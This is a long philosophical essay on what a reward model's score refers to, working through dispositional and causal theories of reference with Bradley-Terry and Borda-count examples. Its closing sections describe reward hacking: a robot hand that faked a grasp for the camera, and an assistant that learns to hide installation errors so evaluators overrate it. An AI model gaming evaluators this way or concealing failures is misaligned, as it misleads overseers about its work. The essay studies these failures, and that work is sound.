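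Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson defend a view on which people's responses determine what a word names but are not part of what it names. On this view, "red" may name a physical property, such as a way of reflecting light. It names that property because the property produces the appearances people relied on when learning the word. Pettit supposes that speakers intend to pick out a common, objective feature, and that when they disagree they look for something to discount, such as bad lighting. Favorable conditions are those that remain after speakers have discounted whatever interferes with this shared aim.

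This could be applied to labels by saying that evaluators' choices pick out the objective feature they are all tracking, which might be accuracy. But that requires something like the practice of discounting. If two evaluators disagree about the canal, look up the date, and agree to ignore fluency next time, they are discounting fluency as they would bad lighting. If the developer only counts votes, the labels don't show which influences the evaluators would have discounted.

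Pettit mentions Johnston's argument for separating the property from the response. We want to say that a thing looks red because it is red, and to mean this as a causal explanation. But if being red is just being disposed to look red, it is doubtful that we can, because looking red would then be the exercise of that disposition and not a separate effect of it. Similarly, "Evaluators chose the answer because it was accurate" is much more informative than "Evaluators chose the answer because it was the kind they would choose." Pettit calls the argument controversial, but it gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that a score refers to what causes evaluators' approval.

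These three views differ on how to treat a confident mistake, such as when an evaluator is wrongly certain that the canal opened in 1859 and chooses the paragraph that gives this date.

- If responses constitute the property, and the other evaluators would choose as she does, the paragraph is the better answer. She could go wrong only by misreading the guidelines, clicking on the wrong answer or otherwise departing from B or C. Her false belief about the canal makes no difference.
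- If responses detect accuracy, she is wrong, and so is her label, however many of the other evaluators agree with her.
- If responses fix what the score names, she is wrong as long as the evaluators' practice would lead them to discount unchecked memory. If they would all go on trusting their memories whatever happened, the feature they are jointly tracking may not be accuracy at all.

### What the score predicts when evaluators differ

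The schema requires that any evaluator of sort B give the response, so when these evaluators disagree about two answers, neither is better than the other. Someone who followed Smith might conclude that nothing has the property, while someone who followed Lewis might narrow B until its members agreed, which would leave a different property for each group. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, and we can work out what that score tracks.

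Suppose that evaluators choose without noise, that 60% of them prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ by 1 unit of utility, and that 40% prefer y₂ by 10 units. The labels favor y₁ 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula matches this frequency when

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41.

The average difference in utility is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so y₂ is better on average by 3.4 units. The fitted score favors y₁ because every label has the same weight, however strong the evaluator's preference, and without noise there are no error rates from which to infer that strength.

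Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, the workshop version of *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data. Examples include differences between evaluators, cognitive processes that make choices look irrational, and the mixing of data labeled by different criteria. They prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a voter ranks it above an alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo, though he and several later writers assumed that the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model.

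The reason is visible in the loss. Suppose every pair of answers to a prompt comes up equally often, the model can give each answer any score, and pᵢⱼ is the share of evaluators who choose answer i over answer j. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to answer i's score to zero gives

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The right side is answer i's Borda count, expressed as the average number of alternatives it beats per evaluator. Adding one half to both sides, as though each answer tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of rᵢ for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

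This has a surprising effect when there are more than two answers. Suppose there is a third answer, y₃, and the 60% group ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃, while the 40% group ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁. The table shows the share of evaluators who choose each answer over each alternative, and the scores that minimize the loss, with y₁ set at zero.

| Answer | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Borda count | Fitted score |
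|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| y₃ | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers y₁ to each of the others, but y₂ now has the highest score. No evaluator has changed their preference between y₁ and y₂. The fitted model gives y₁ only a 42% chance of beating y₂, although 60% of evaluators choose y₁, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three frequencies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to follow majorities among the known weaknesses that preference learning inherits from Borda count. It also describes Borda count as favoring consensus candidates, which some developers might consider an advantage.

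Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to misreport, as Hadfield-Menell says in a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*. Suppose the 40% group really ranks y₁ second. If its members label honestly, y₁ has a count of 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 and beats y₂, which has 1.4. If they pretend to prefer y₃ to y₁, they produce the table above, in which their favorite, y₂, wins.

If evaluators' responses constitute the property, the score in this idealized case ranks answers by how likely an evaluator from the hired group is to prefer them to an answer from the training pool. This is a legitimate dispositional property, but C must include the pool of alternatives. This ranking matches the order of average utility in some circumstances, such as when all evaluators have the same utilities and the same kind of noise, and reverses that order in others.

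Real reward models can't adjust each answer's score separately, so their rankings can contradict the evaluators'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in an answer's features. Even if every evaluator ranks answer a above answer b, the reward that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss can put b above a. Their proof uses two answers with almost identical features, so the fit to the other answers determines their order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a way to reweight the loss that prevents such reversals. No reweighting can make scores match cyclic preferences, in which evaluators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, because a would have to score higher than itself. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cycles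 arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

The choice of rule has a larger effect once a policy optimizes the score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that without the penalty for moving away from an earlier model, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. In the two-answer case, every user would get y₁, including the 40% who much prefer y₂. With the penalty, the result also depends on how likely each answer was before training.

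### Conditions that contain the answer

A developer who dislikes the three-minute version of the property can idealize it. Loeb (1995) explains why idealizing is attractive in theories of a person's good. What is good for someone is plausibly linked to what moves her, but not to what moves her while she is mistaken or ill-informed, so these theories are based on what would move her if she knew the facts. Similarly, the developer could define the better answer as the one evaluators would choose if they were fully informed, careful and unaffected by style.

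One objection is that the ideal conditions may presuppose the property they are meant to define. If "fully informed" means knowing which answer is accurate, and "unaffected by style" means that only accuracy affects the choice, the definition is true but does not explain what accuracy is. Smith's account of rightness faces a version of this objection, since his principles of reason already include the word "desirable".

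The developer can reply by listing the conditions in other terms, such as an hour per comparison, access to the canal company's records, and both answers rewritten in the same plain style. That removes the circularity, but evaluators might still choose the wrong date under those conditions, so their choices are no longer guaranteed to be correct. Pettit's idea of favorable conditions may do better, since it relies on how people resolve disagreements and doesn't mention accuracy. But it fits the view that people's responses determine which property a word names, and gives little support to the view that those responses constitute the property.

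I think the reply works well for properties such as readability but badly for accuracy, because a list of ordinary conditions only describes a good way to find out whether something is accurate.

An idealized definition also doesn't establish what the score refers to. The developer trained the reward model on choices that people made in three minutes, and nobody made any choices under the ideal conditions. Even if the definition picked out accuracy exactly, we would still have to explain why the score refers to accuracy and not to what people approve of in three minutes.

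### Dispositions to make mistakes

Kripke objects to dispositional answers to the plus and quus puzzle. On such an answer, a person means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to give sums as answers. But many people are also disposed to make mistakes, for example by forgetting to carry when the numbers are long. If meaning followed dispositions, such a person would mean a function that matches her mistaken answers, so they would not be errors. Kripke adds that a disposition determines only what she will answer, not what she should answer if she means addition.

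The same is true of evaluators who tend to trust confident prose. A definition based on all their dispositions makes this tendency part of the standard instead of a weakness. We could exclude it by considering only what evaluators would choose when nothing interferes with their judgment, but then we would have to say what counts as interference. Defining interference as whatever leads evaluators away from the accurate answer would bring back the circularity of the idealized conditions.

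A better reply is that people are disposed to correct themselves. On Pettit's theory, as Yates describes it, someone who applies the word "red" is also disposed to withhold judgment when others disagree, and to treat conditions that regularly produce disagreement as abnormal. The evaluator who chose the paragraph may likewise be disposed to change her label when a colleague shows her the date in a reference book. If so, her original choice was a mistake by the standard of her own dispositions. Yates writes that the theory promises to answer at least some of Kripke's points.

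How well this works depends on what counts as a correction. An evaluator who changes a wrong label after checking a reference book might also abandon a correct one after seeing a convincing forgery, so we need a reason to count the first change as a correction and the second as the result of interference. Pettit can reply that evaluators aim to track a common feature, and that forgeries would frustrate this aim once people compared their judgments. Kripke's skeptic would ask what makes it that feature and not a quus-like variant, and citing further dispositions would not obviously answer him. Smith, who cites Kripke in passing, makes the more modest point that our answer of 12 to 7 + 5 also rests on a disposition we must take for granted, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary.

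None of this is a problem for a developer who wants the score to refer to approval. An evaluator who tends to be misled about canals is not thereby wrong about what they approve of. Kripke's objection therefore counts much more against defining accuracy by evaluators' dispositions than against defining approval that way.

### When the test changes the response

The schema treats a disposition as a fact about what would happen if someone ran the test. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reports that many philosophers believe counterexamples by C. B. Martin, Alexander Bird and others have refuted it. In Martin's best-known case, a device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is dead until then, even though it would carry a current if touched. In one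 of Bird's cases, a poison taken with an antidote is still disposed to kill, but the antidote masks the disposition.

Labeling can change or mask the disposition it is supposed to reveal. An evaluator who usually believes fluent paragraphs may start checking dates as soon as a screen asks her which answer is better. Or she may still prefer short answers but choose the long one because the guidelines praise detail.

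In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis responds to Martin by asking what would happen if the thing kept the internal basis of its disposition throughout the test. The dead wire would carry no current if it stayed as it is now, so it is not disposed to. Similarly, we would ask what the evaluator would choose if the question left her reading habits unchanged. Lewis's repair handles dispositions that the test alters, but it helps less with masks, since the poison keeps its basis even while the antidote prevents the harm.

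Whether the developer needs the repair depends on C. If the property is what evaluators choose when a developer asks them to compare answers under these guidelines, the question and the guidelines are part of C, and the labels show exactly that disposition. If the property is what users would approve of while reading on their own, the labels are only indirect evidence. The developer could then compare the labels with choices people make without being asked to evaluate, such as which answer they copy or act on, or vary the guidelines and see which preferences remain.

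## Finding the property that causes the score

On a causal account, a score refers to the property that causes it in the right way. The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the picture looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. Similarly, accuracy and length may fit a set of scores about equally well even though only one of them produced the scores.

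Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those tuned with human feedback, have a causal history that connects them to the world and lets their internal states be about it. A reward model handles only text, but it can have such a history too. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, people recorded the date, an evaluator looked it up and chose the answer "1869", and training adjusted the model's parameters to fit her choice.

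It is hard to say what "in the right way" means, because many other things also helped to cause the score. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Richard Boyd and Gareth Evans gave different accounts of which causes count. They were writing about thoughts and words, and might not have accepted the results of extending their accounts to reward models.

### One score with two causes

Suppose that the finished reward model for the question-answering assistant scores answers by the formula

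score = 0.5 × accurate + 1.5 × long,

where "accurate" and "long" are each 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Half of all answers are accurate. Of the accurate answers 90% are long, and of the inaccurate ones 10% are.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 45% | 2.0 |
| Inaccurate and long (the paragraph that gives 1859) | 5% | 1.5 |
| Accurate and short ("1869") | 5% | 0.5 |
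| Inaccurate and short | 45% | 0 |

Accurate answers average 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.85 points and inaccurate ones 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, a difference of 1.70. Length accounts for 1.20 of those points, but a developer who saw only the averages might conclude that accuracy drives the score. An experiment that changes one feature at a time can separate the two effects. Correcting the date in the paragraph and changing nothing else raises its score by only 0.5, while expanding "1869" into a long answer with the same date raises its score by 1.5.

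On the simplest causal account, a high score refers to whatever produces high scores. This raises Fodor's disjunction problem again, because the score then seems to refer to being accurate or long. The paragraph with the wrong date is long, so its high score is not a mistake. The disjunction also depends on which scores we count as high. Scores above 0.25 go to exactly the answers that are accurate or long, scores above 1 to the long ones, and scores above 1.75 to those that are both. No cutoff separates accurate answers from inaccurate ones, because "1869" is accurate but scores below the paragraph with the wrong date. The training data don't determine a cutoff either, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged.

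### What high scores indicated during training

In Dretske's strict sense of information, which allows no exceptions, a score above 1 carries the information that an answer is long. It doesn't carry the information that the answer is accurate, since a tenth of the answers that score above 1 are inaccurate. An exact score can carry that information, because scores of 2 and 0.5 occur only with accurate answers. Someone who knew the formula could infer that "1869" is accurate from its score of 0.5, even though a wrong answer scores higher. But this is of little use to a developer whose policy learns to produce higher-scoring answers. In a real reward model, many features contribute to the total, so there would probably be no total that occurs only with accurate answers.

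Dretske added a learning period to his theory to allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who trains an animal to tell real dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs in good light, until an internal signal acquires the function of responding to dogs. If a fox sets off the signal after training, the animal has made a mistake. The function of a reward model's score would depend on the training answers. If they had the mix in the table, scores above 1 always indicated length but only usually indicated accuracy, so their function would seem to be indicating length. If every long training answer had been accurate and every short one inaccurate, high scores would have indicated both properties perfectly, and the learning period would give no reason to choose between them.

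Fodor objected that a fox would also have set off the signal if the animal had met one just before training ended, so we might equally say that the animal learned to respond to dogs or foxes. Likewise, the reward model would have given the paragraph 1.5 points if it had appeared in the last batch of training data. A defender of Dretske could reply that the batch would have included a label. If the evaluator preferred "1869", the update would have narrowed the gap between the two scores, whereas nobody corrects the model after training. This reply has some force, but it relies on evaluators who check dates. If the evaluator had believed the paragraph, the update would have widened the gap.

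Fodor's objection that learning has no clear end is weaker here because a developer can stop updating the parameters. He also suspected that the theory gets "dog" instead of "dog or fox" only by relying on what the teacher meant to teach. That would be a serious fault in a theory of how thoughts first acquire content, but it is less serious for an artifact. A percent sign means percent because people have arranged for it to, and a developer might arrange for a score to mean accuracy in the same way. But if the arrangement were enough, the score would mean accuracy even if a bug had reversed every training label.

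### Fodor's test in the frozen model and across retraining

Fodor's own theory distinguishes causes by how they depend on one another. Foxes sometimes cause a person to think "dog", but only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too, whereas foxes could stop causing it without affecting dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions. A symbol means X if:

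1. it is a law that Xs cause the symbol,
2. anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round,
3. this dependence is synchronic, meaning that if the link between Xs and the symbol broke, the other links would break at the same moment.

We can apply this test to the frozen reward model, whose parameters no longer change. If someone edits the model to remove the points for accuracy, the score becomes 1.5 × long, and its link with length survives. If they remove the points for length instead, the score becomes 0.5 × accurate, and its link with accuracy survives. Neither link depends on the other, so the score refers to neither accuracy nor length.

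Whether the score refers to "accurate or long" depends on how we read the second condition. If the condition covers only answers that lack the property, "accurate or long" meets it trivially, because answers that are neither accurate nor long earn no points. If it also covers other properties of the same answers, "accurate or long" fails, because accuracy would still earn points even if length stopped earning them. On either reading, the high score doesn't misrepresent the paragraph as accurate.

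*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* quotes a passage in which Fodor also states the theory in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. For a symbol to mean cow, a world where only cows cause it must be nearer to ours than any world where other things cause it and cows don't. If we measure nearness by how much the two numbers in the formula have to change, a model that rewards only length is 0.5 points away, and one that rewards only accuracy is 1.5 points away. By that measure, the score refers to length. But there are other ways to measure nearness, and a neural network has no separate number that sets how much it rewards each property.

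The result changes if the developer compares this model with versions retrained on other labels. Suppose the evaluators wanted accuracy and didn't care about length, but the model came to rely on length because it was easier to detect and the data was limited. If the developer retrained the model on choices by people indifferent to accuracy, long answers would no longer win more often, and the score would lose its links with both length and accuracy. If the original evaluators instead compared answers of equal length, their choices would still train the model to reward accuracy, but not length. So the link with length depends on the evaluators' preference for accuracy, but the link with accuracy doesn't depend on length. This resembles Fodor's pattern, and it would make the paragraph's high score a mistake.

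The result depends on why the evaluators chose as they did. If they liked long answers for their own sake, the two links are independent even across retraining. If they chose by length alone, and accurate answers scored higher only because they tended to be longer, the dependence is reversed and the score refers to length.

Fodor's third condition excludes the comparison across retraining, for good reason. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog salivated at a bell only because food had made it salivate earlier. The bell's effect depended on the food's effect, but salivation doesn't mean food. Similarly, long answers get points because evaluators preferred accurate answers in the training comparisons. The frozen model would still give long answers 1.5 points even if every evaluator stopped caring about accuracy.

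Whether the same scores count as being about accuracy therefore depends on which comparison we allow. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, draws the same contrast between Fodor's synchronic dependencies and Dretske's account of how a state acquired its function, and argues that neither theory succeeds. A developer who thinks the training history matters has reason to adopt a historical account, but can't cite Fodor in support of it. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we must ask whether the relevant laws have the required dependence in actual cases, so imagining a model that passes Fodor's test isn't enough.

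A judge model with a written rubric might pass this test. Suppose that the judge favors long answers only while its rubric asks for accuracy. Deleting the word "accurate" would then remove the effect of length at once, while an instruction to ignore length would leave the effect of accuracy in place. This dependence is synchronic, meaning that it holds in the judge as it is now. But explaining it by saying that the judge treats length as a sign of accuracy already assumes that some state of the judge is about accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to Fodor's theory, that a symbol's link to foxes seems to depend on its link to dogs in the required way only because we already associate the symbol with dogs. Finding a state inside the judge that correlates with accuracy wouldn't show that the state is about accuracy. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger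 and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between internal activations and a target property grows with the size of the model.

Another objection is that almost nothing passes the test. Electrodes in the right place could cause the brain state that dogs cause, even if dogs could not cause it. Similarly, someone can tune a string of characters to get a high score from a reward model. If that string would score highly even in a model whose score didn't depend on accuracy, then accuracy fails the second condition, however well the rest of the model behaves.

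### The property that anchors the training

Philosophers have also applied causal theories to AI systems. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which a bank trains to match the verdicts of human credit assessors. SmartCredit outputs that a customer named Lucie is high risk, and Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output mean that. They argue that the answer lies in the network's relations to its surroundings and to the people who made and use it, rather than in its calculations. Saul Kripke took the same approach to names. In his account, someone gives a baby a name, and later speakers pass the name on, each intending to refer to the same person.

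SmartCredit has no intentions, and nobody gave its outputs a meaning by naming something. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract pattern that people and machines could share. They propose that training anchors the system to a property. SmartCredit's outputs express the property of being high risk because people labeled past cases as high or low risk, and training rewarded the network for matching those labels.

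They then ask what happens when labels are wrong. Pat, who prepares the data, labels three people as high risk although they repaid their loans. On one version of the proposal, the anchor is the property that all the cases with the same label actually share. SmartCredit might then be about the property of being either high risk or one of those three people. On another version, the anchor is the property Pat intends the label to indicate, so her three mistakes don't change what SmartCredit is about.

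Preference data complicate both versions. The answers that evaluators chose include the paragraph with the wrong date, so they aren't all accurate. They did all win a comparison, and that property is close to approval. For the version that appeals to intentions, we have to decide whose intentions count. Pat both knows what the system is for and writes the labels, but a developer usually hires other people to compare answers. The developer may intend the labels to indicate accuracy, while the evaluators, who were asked only "Which answer do you prefer?", intend them to indicate a preference. The developer could remove this conflict by asking about accuracy, though evaluators would still make mistakes.

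Cappelen and Dever use Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first they still use the name to refer to the man who left, and what they believe about the stranger is misinformation. As they get to know the stranger, he gradually becomes the dominant source of what they believe, and the name comes to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system can likewise denote the object that is the dominant source of a body of information it received in training.

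Evans's idea concerns people and things, and Cappelen and Dever apply it only to those. If we extend it to properties, a score refers to whichever property was the dominant source of the labels. Suppose evaluators looked up the facts in 300 of 1,000 comparisons and went by their impressions in the other 700. Convincingness is then the source of more labels, but Evans didn't think dominance depended on quantity alone, and we might give the 300 checked labels more weight because they are better evidence. In that case, the score refers to accuracy, and the model's bonus for length is like the villagers' misinformation. If the developer kept adding unchecked labels, the reference could shift to convincingness without anyone deciding that it should.

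Cappelen and Dever think that dominance depends partly on what interpreters care about. They recommend choosing the version of a theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. They adapt this from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who wanted to maximize the knowledge of the person being interpreted. In one of their cases, SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin, and we have to decide whether its output means "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator, or high risk". The better reading depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants true answers learns more by reading a high score as a fallible sign of accuracy than as a sign of length, which anyone can measure by counting words. This approach allows for error, but two developers with different aims could read the same score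 differently and both be right. Someone who already thinks the standard of correctness comes only from the developer may find little to disagree with here.

### What makes something a stop-sign detector

Cappelen and Dever answer a skeptic who accepts all this but sees no need for reference. The skeptic treats a trained network's output as evidence that a photograph shows a stop sign, without supposing that the output is about stop signs. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the network a stop-sign detector at all. We know from its training only that it responds to some structural property, which they call S, that most of the photographs with stop signs had and most of the others lacked. S may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice can make such a network fail, and two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to quite different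 properties.

In the reward-model example, we know that S is 0.5 × accurate + 1.5 × long. If 90% of high-scoring answers are accurate in a fresh random sample, we should expect roughly the same in other samples drawn in the same way. So Cappelen and Dever's claim that we have no reason to expect S and stop signs to keep coinciding in new cases seems too strong. But training a policy on the score changes which answers the reward model scores, and the sample gives little evidence about those.

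Their argument also separates what causes each output from what anchored the training. S causes each output, but on their positive proposal the output is about stop signs, because the labels anchored the training to stop signs. Similarly, length causes most of the paragraph's score, but the score could still be about accuracy if accuracy anchored the training.

### Boyd's account after labeling stops

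Anchoring depends on a completed process, whereas Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) ties reference to an ongoing one. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. Boyd's examples of such mechanisms include fairly accurate ways of recognizing instances, the spread of true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they operate, the property regulates the use of the term. Boyd applies this account to the word "good". The best-known objection, Moral Twin Earth, imagines a second community in which a different property regulates the use of moral words.

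Suppose that every month the developer collects labels on high-scoring answers from evaluators who look up the facts, then retrains the model. Long wrong answers lose points each time, so the scores match accuracy more closely. On Boyd's account, accuracy then regulates the scoring even if the current model still gives more points for length, because the account considers how the use of a term tends to change over time. If the evaluators never look anything up, the scores may instead come to match how convincing the answers are.

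Now suppose labeling ends and the developer trains a policy on the frozen reward model. When training begins, 90% of the answers that score above 1 are accurate. The policy then learns to make every answer long, and every answer scores above 1, but only half are accurate. The labeling that had made high scores a more reliable sign of accuracy has stopped, and optimizing the policy is making them less reliable.

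If the definition requires mechanisms that still operate, the score no longer refers to accuracy. That seems too strict, since a Latin text about water is still about water although no Romans are left to correct how the word is used. Boyd offers his definition only "roughly, and for nondegenerate cases", so perhaps past regulation is enough here. We could also apply the account to the developer's whole practice, since Boyd's mechanisms belong to a community of speakers and one frozen model is more like a single speaker's fixed habit. On that reading, regulation can continue even though no parameter changes, but only as long as staff check the scores against the facts and replace models that do badly.

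Ruling out accuracy doesn't by itself mean that the score refers to length, even though every high-scoring answer is long. For Boyd, reference also requires that people's coordinated use of a term give them significant knowledge of the property. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* emphasizes this condition and says critics usually overlook it. Length doesn't meet the condition, because people can count the words and so don't learn about length from the scores.

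Boyd also allows a term to refer to a cluster of properties, as he thinks "healthy" does. Some process must tend to keep the properties together. Perhaps the score refers to thoroughness, a cluster that includes accuracy and length. This is plausible for answers by careful people, because someone who looks up the facts often explains them at more length too. But a policy that only adds words makes answers longer without making them more accurate, so length and accuracy no longer go together.

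Cappelen and Dever describe a harder case, a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after its labeled training has ended. It might learn to correct mistakes in the original labels, discover a medically sounder category than cancer, or drift into tracking a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. They doubt that simply applying Kripke's picture is enough to determine when the outputs are still about cancer, and they suspect that the answer may depend on decisions people have yet to make. Regulation over time fairly clearly implies that the outputs are still about cancer if the detector corrects mistakes, and that they aren't if it drifts. It is less helpful if "cancer" itself turns out to be a confused category.

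### How the verdicts differ

We can compare the accounts by assuming that most of the evaluators' choices were based on checked facts, that the evaluators did not prefer longer answers, and that the training answers had the same mix as in the example.

| Account | What decides reference | What the score refers to | Is the high score for the wrong paragraph a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What high scores indicated during training | Length | No |
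| Fodor | Which link depends on which in the frozen model | Nothing, or "accurate or long" | Not about accuracy |
| Evans, extended to properties | The dominant source of the labels | Accuracy | Yes |
| Boyd | What regulates scoring over time | Accuracy, while checking and retraining continue | Yes, while they continue |

The score refers to accuracy only on the accounts of Evans and Boyd, where facts about the evaluators and the developer's practice count. Someone with only the frozen model could run Fodor's test, but would need to know how the evaluators chose to apply Evans's account. A developer who wants to claim that a score refers to accuracy should therefore record which labels are based on a checked source and what happened when evaluators disagreed.

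If the records show that the evaluators never checked anything, then on Evans's account the score probably refers to convincingness, and Boyd's may agree. The results for Dretske and Fodor stay the same, because the frozen model and the mix of training answers haven't changed. Even evaluators who did check were responding to a date on a page, so a causal account must also explain why the score refers to the answer's accuracy rather than its agreement with the reference book.

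## Separating the property from its appearance to evaluators

The causal chain from the canal's opening to the reward model's score also includes the answer itself, what the evaluator sees on her screen and in her reference book, the judgment she forms, and the label she records.

The distality problem is the difficulty of saying which link in a causal chain a signal refers to. When someone sees a cat, the cat reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes a brain state. We say this state is about the cat, but the light and the image also cause it, and more reliably, since a good picture of a cat could produce much the same image with no cat present.

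In the disjunction problem, the rival causes are alternatives, such as cats and foxes. Here, they usually all occur together, so a common remedy fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this remedy, which takes a state to be about whatever can cause it in conditions where only the right things can. Good light might rule out a fox as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the image on the retina, which is there whenever someone sees a cat clearly.

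Every link in the evaluator's chain gives us a property that the score might refer to.

| Link | Property of the answer | Case that separates it from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, together with the answer | Accuracy | – |
| The answer's text | Having certain words in a certain style | The name of the current prime minister stays on the page after an election |
| What the evaluator sees | Agreement with the evidence in front of her | The reference book has a misprint |
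| Her judgment | Seeming accurate to her | She misreads the book |
| The label | Being the answer she chose | She clicks on the wrong answer |
| The score | Having whatever features raise the score | Training fits the labels imperfectly |

These cases are rare if evaluators are careful, so the labels fit all six properties fairly well. The causal accounts appeal to the source of the labels, but this doesn't identify a single property either, because if the canal's opening is a source of the evaluator's label, so is the page where she read about it.

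### The robot hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot whose task was to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

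As long as the robot either grasped the object or visibly missed it, the labels fit "grasps the object" and "looks on video as if it grasps the object" equally well. Once the policy began placing the hand in front of the object, evaluators approved attempts that only looked like grasps. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. Evaluators could then label a hand on the object differently from a hand in front of it, but their labels still couldn't separate grasping from looking like grasping with the lines in view.

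Another limit of video is that a person watching a clip can't directly see torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalties for large torques that the standard versions of their robot tasks include. Their reward model, however, took the robot's observations and actions as input. A reward model's input can therefore include information about the world that its evaluators lack, even though its labels depend only on what they saw.

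### When evaluators see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the policy sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only an observation o. She forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each course of events s that could have produced o. She compares observations by their expected value under this belief, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

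Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events, and suppose that each course of events always produces the same observation, o(s). If the developer trains as though evaluators saw everything, then with unlimited data the learned value is, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all courses of events s′.

This is the value the evaluator expects after seeing o(s), so two sequences of events that look the same to her get the same score, however different they are.

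In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −5, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values that log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

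| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 | (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training favors hiding errors, and would do so unless the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%. Lang and colleagues call this problem deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to evaluators and they overestimate it by more on average. A policy can meet this definition without intending to deceive.

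Lang and colleagues call the other failure overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value to stop evaluators from underestimating how well it did. For example, some programs install without printing anything, and a suspicious evaluator may take the silence to mean that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They prove that a policy that maximizes the learned value but not the true value must show at least one of the two failures relative to any truly optimal policy that scores lower on the learned value.

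Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes avoid both failures by modeling what evaluators believe, but that some ambiguity can remain even if the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited labels. Another value function fits the labels equally well if it differs from the true one by a constant, plus amounts that average to zero under every belief the evaluator forms. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices fit a value of 6 for both, but they also fit −88 without the command and 100 with it, which also average 6. A policy trained on the second pair of values would hide errors every time.

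Lang and colleagues also tried this on four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Training that took account of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three cases, and ordinary training found it in none. In one of the three, their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck.

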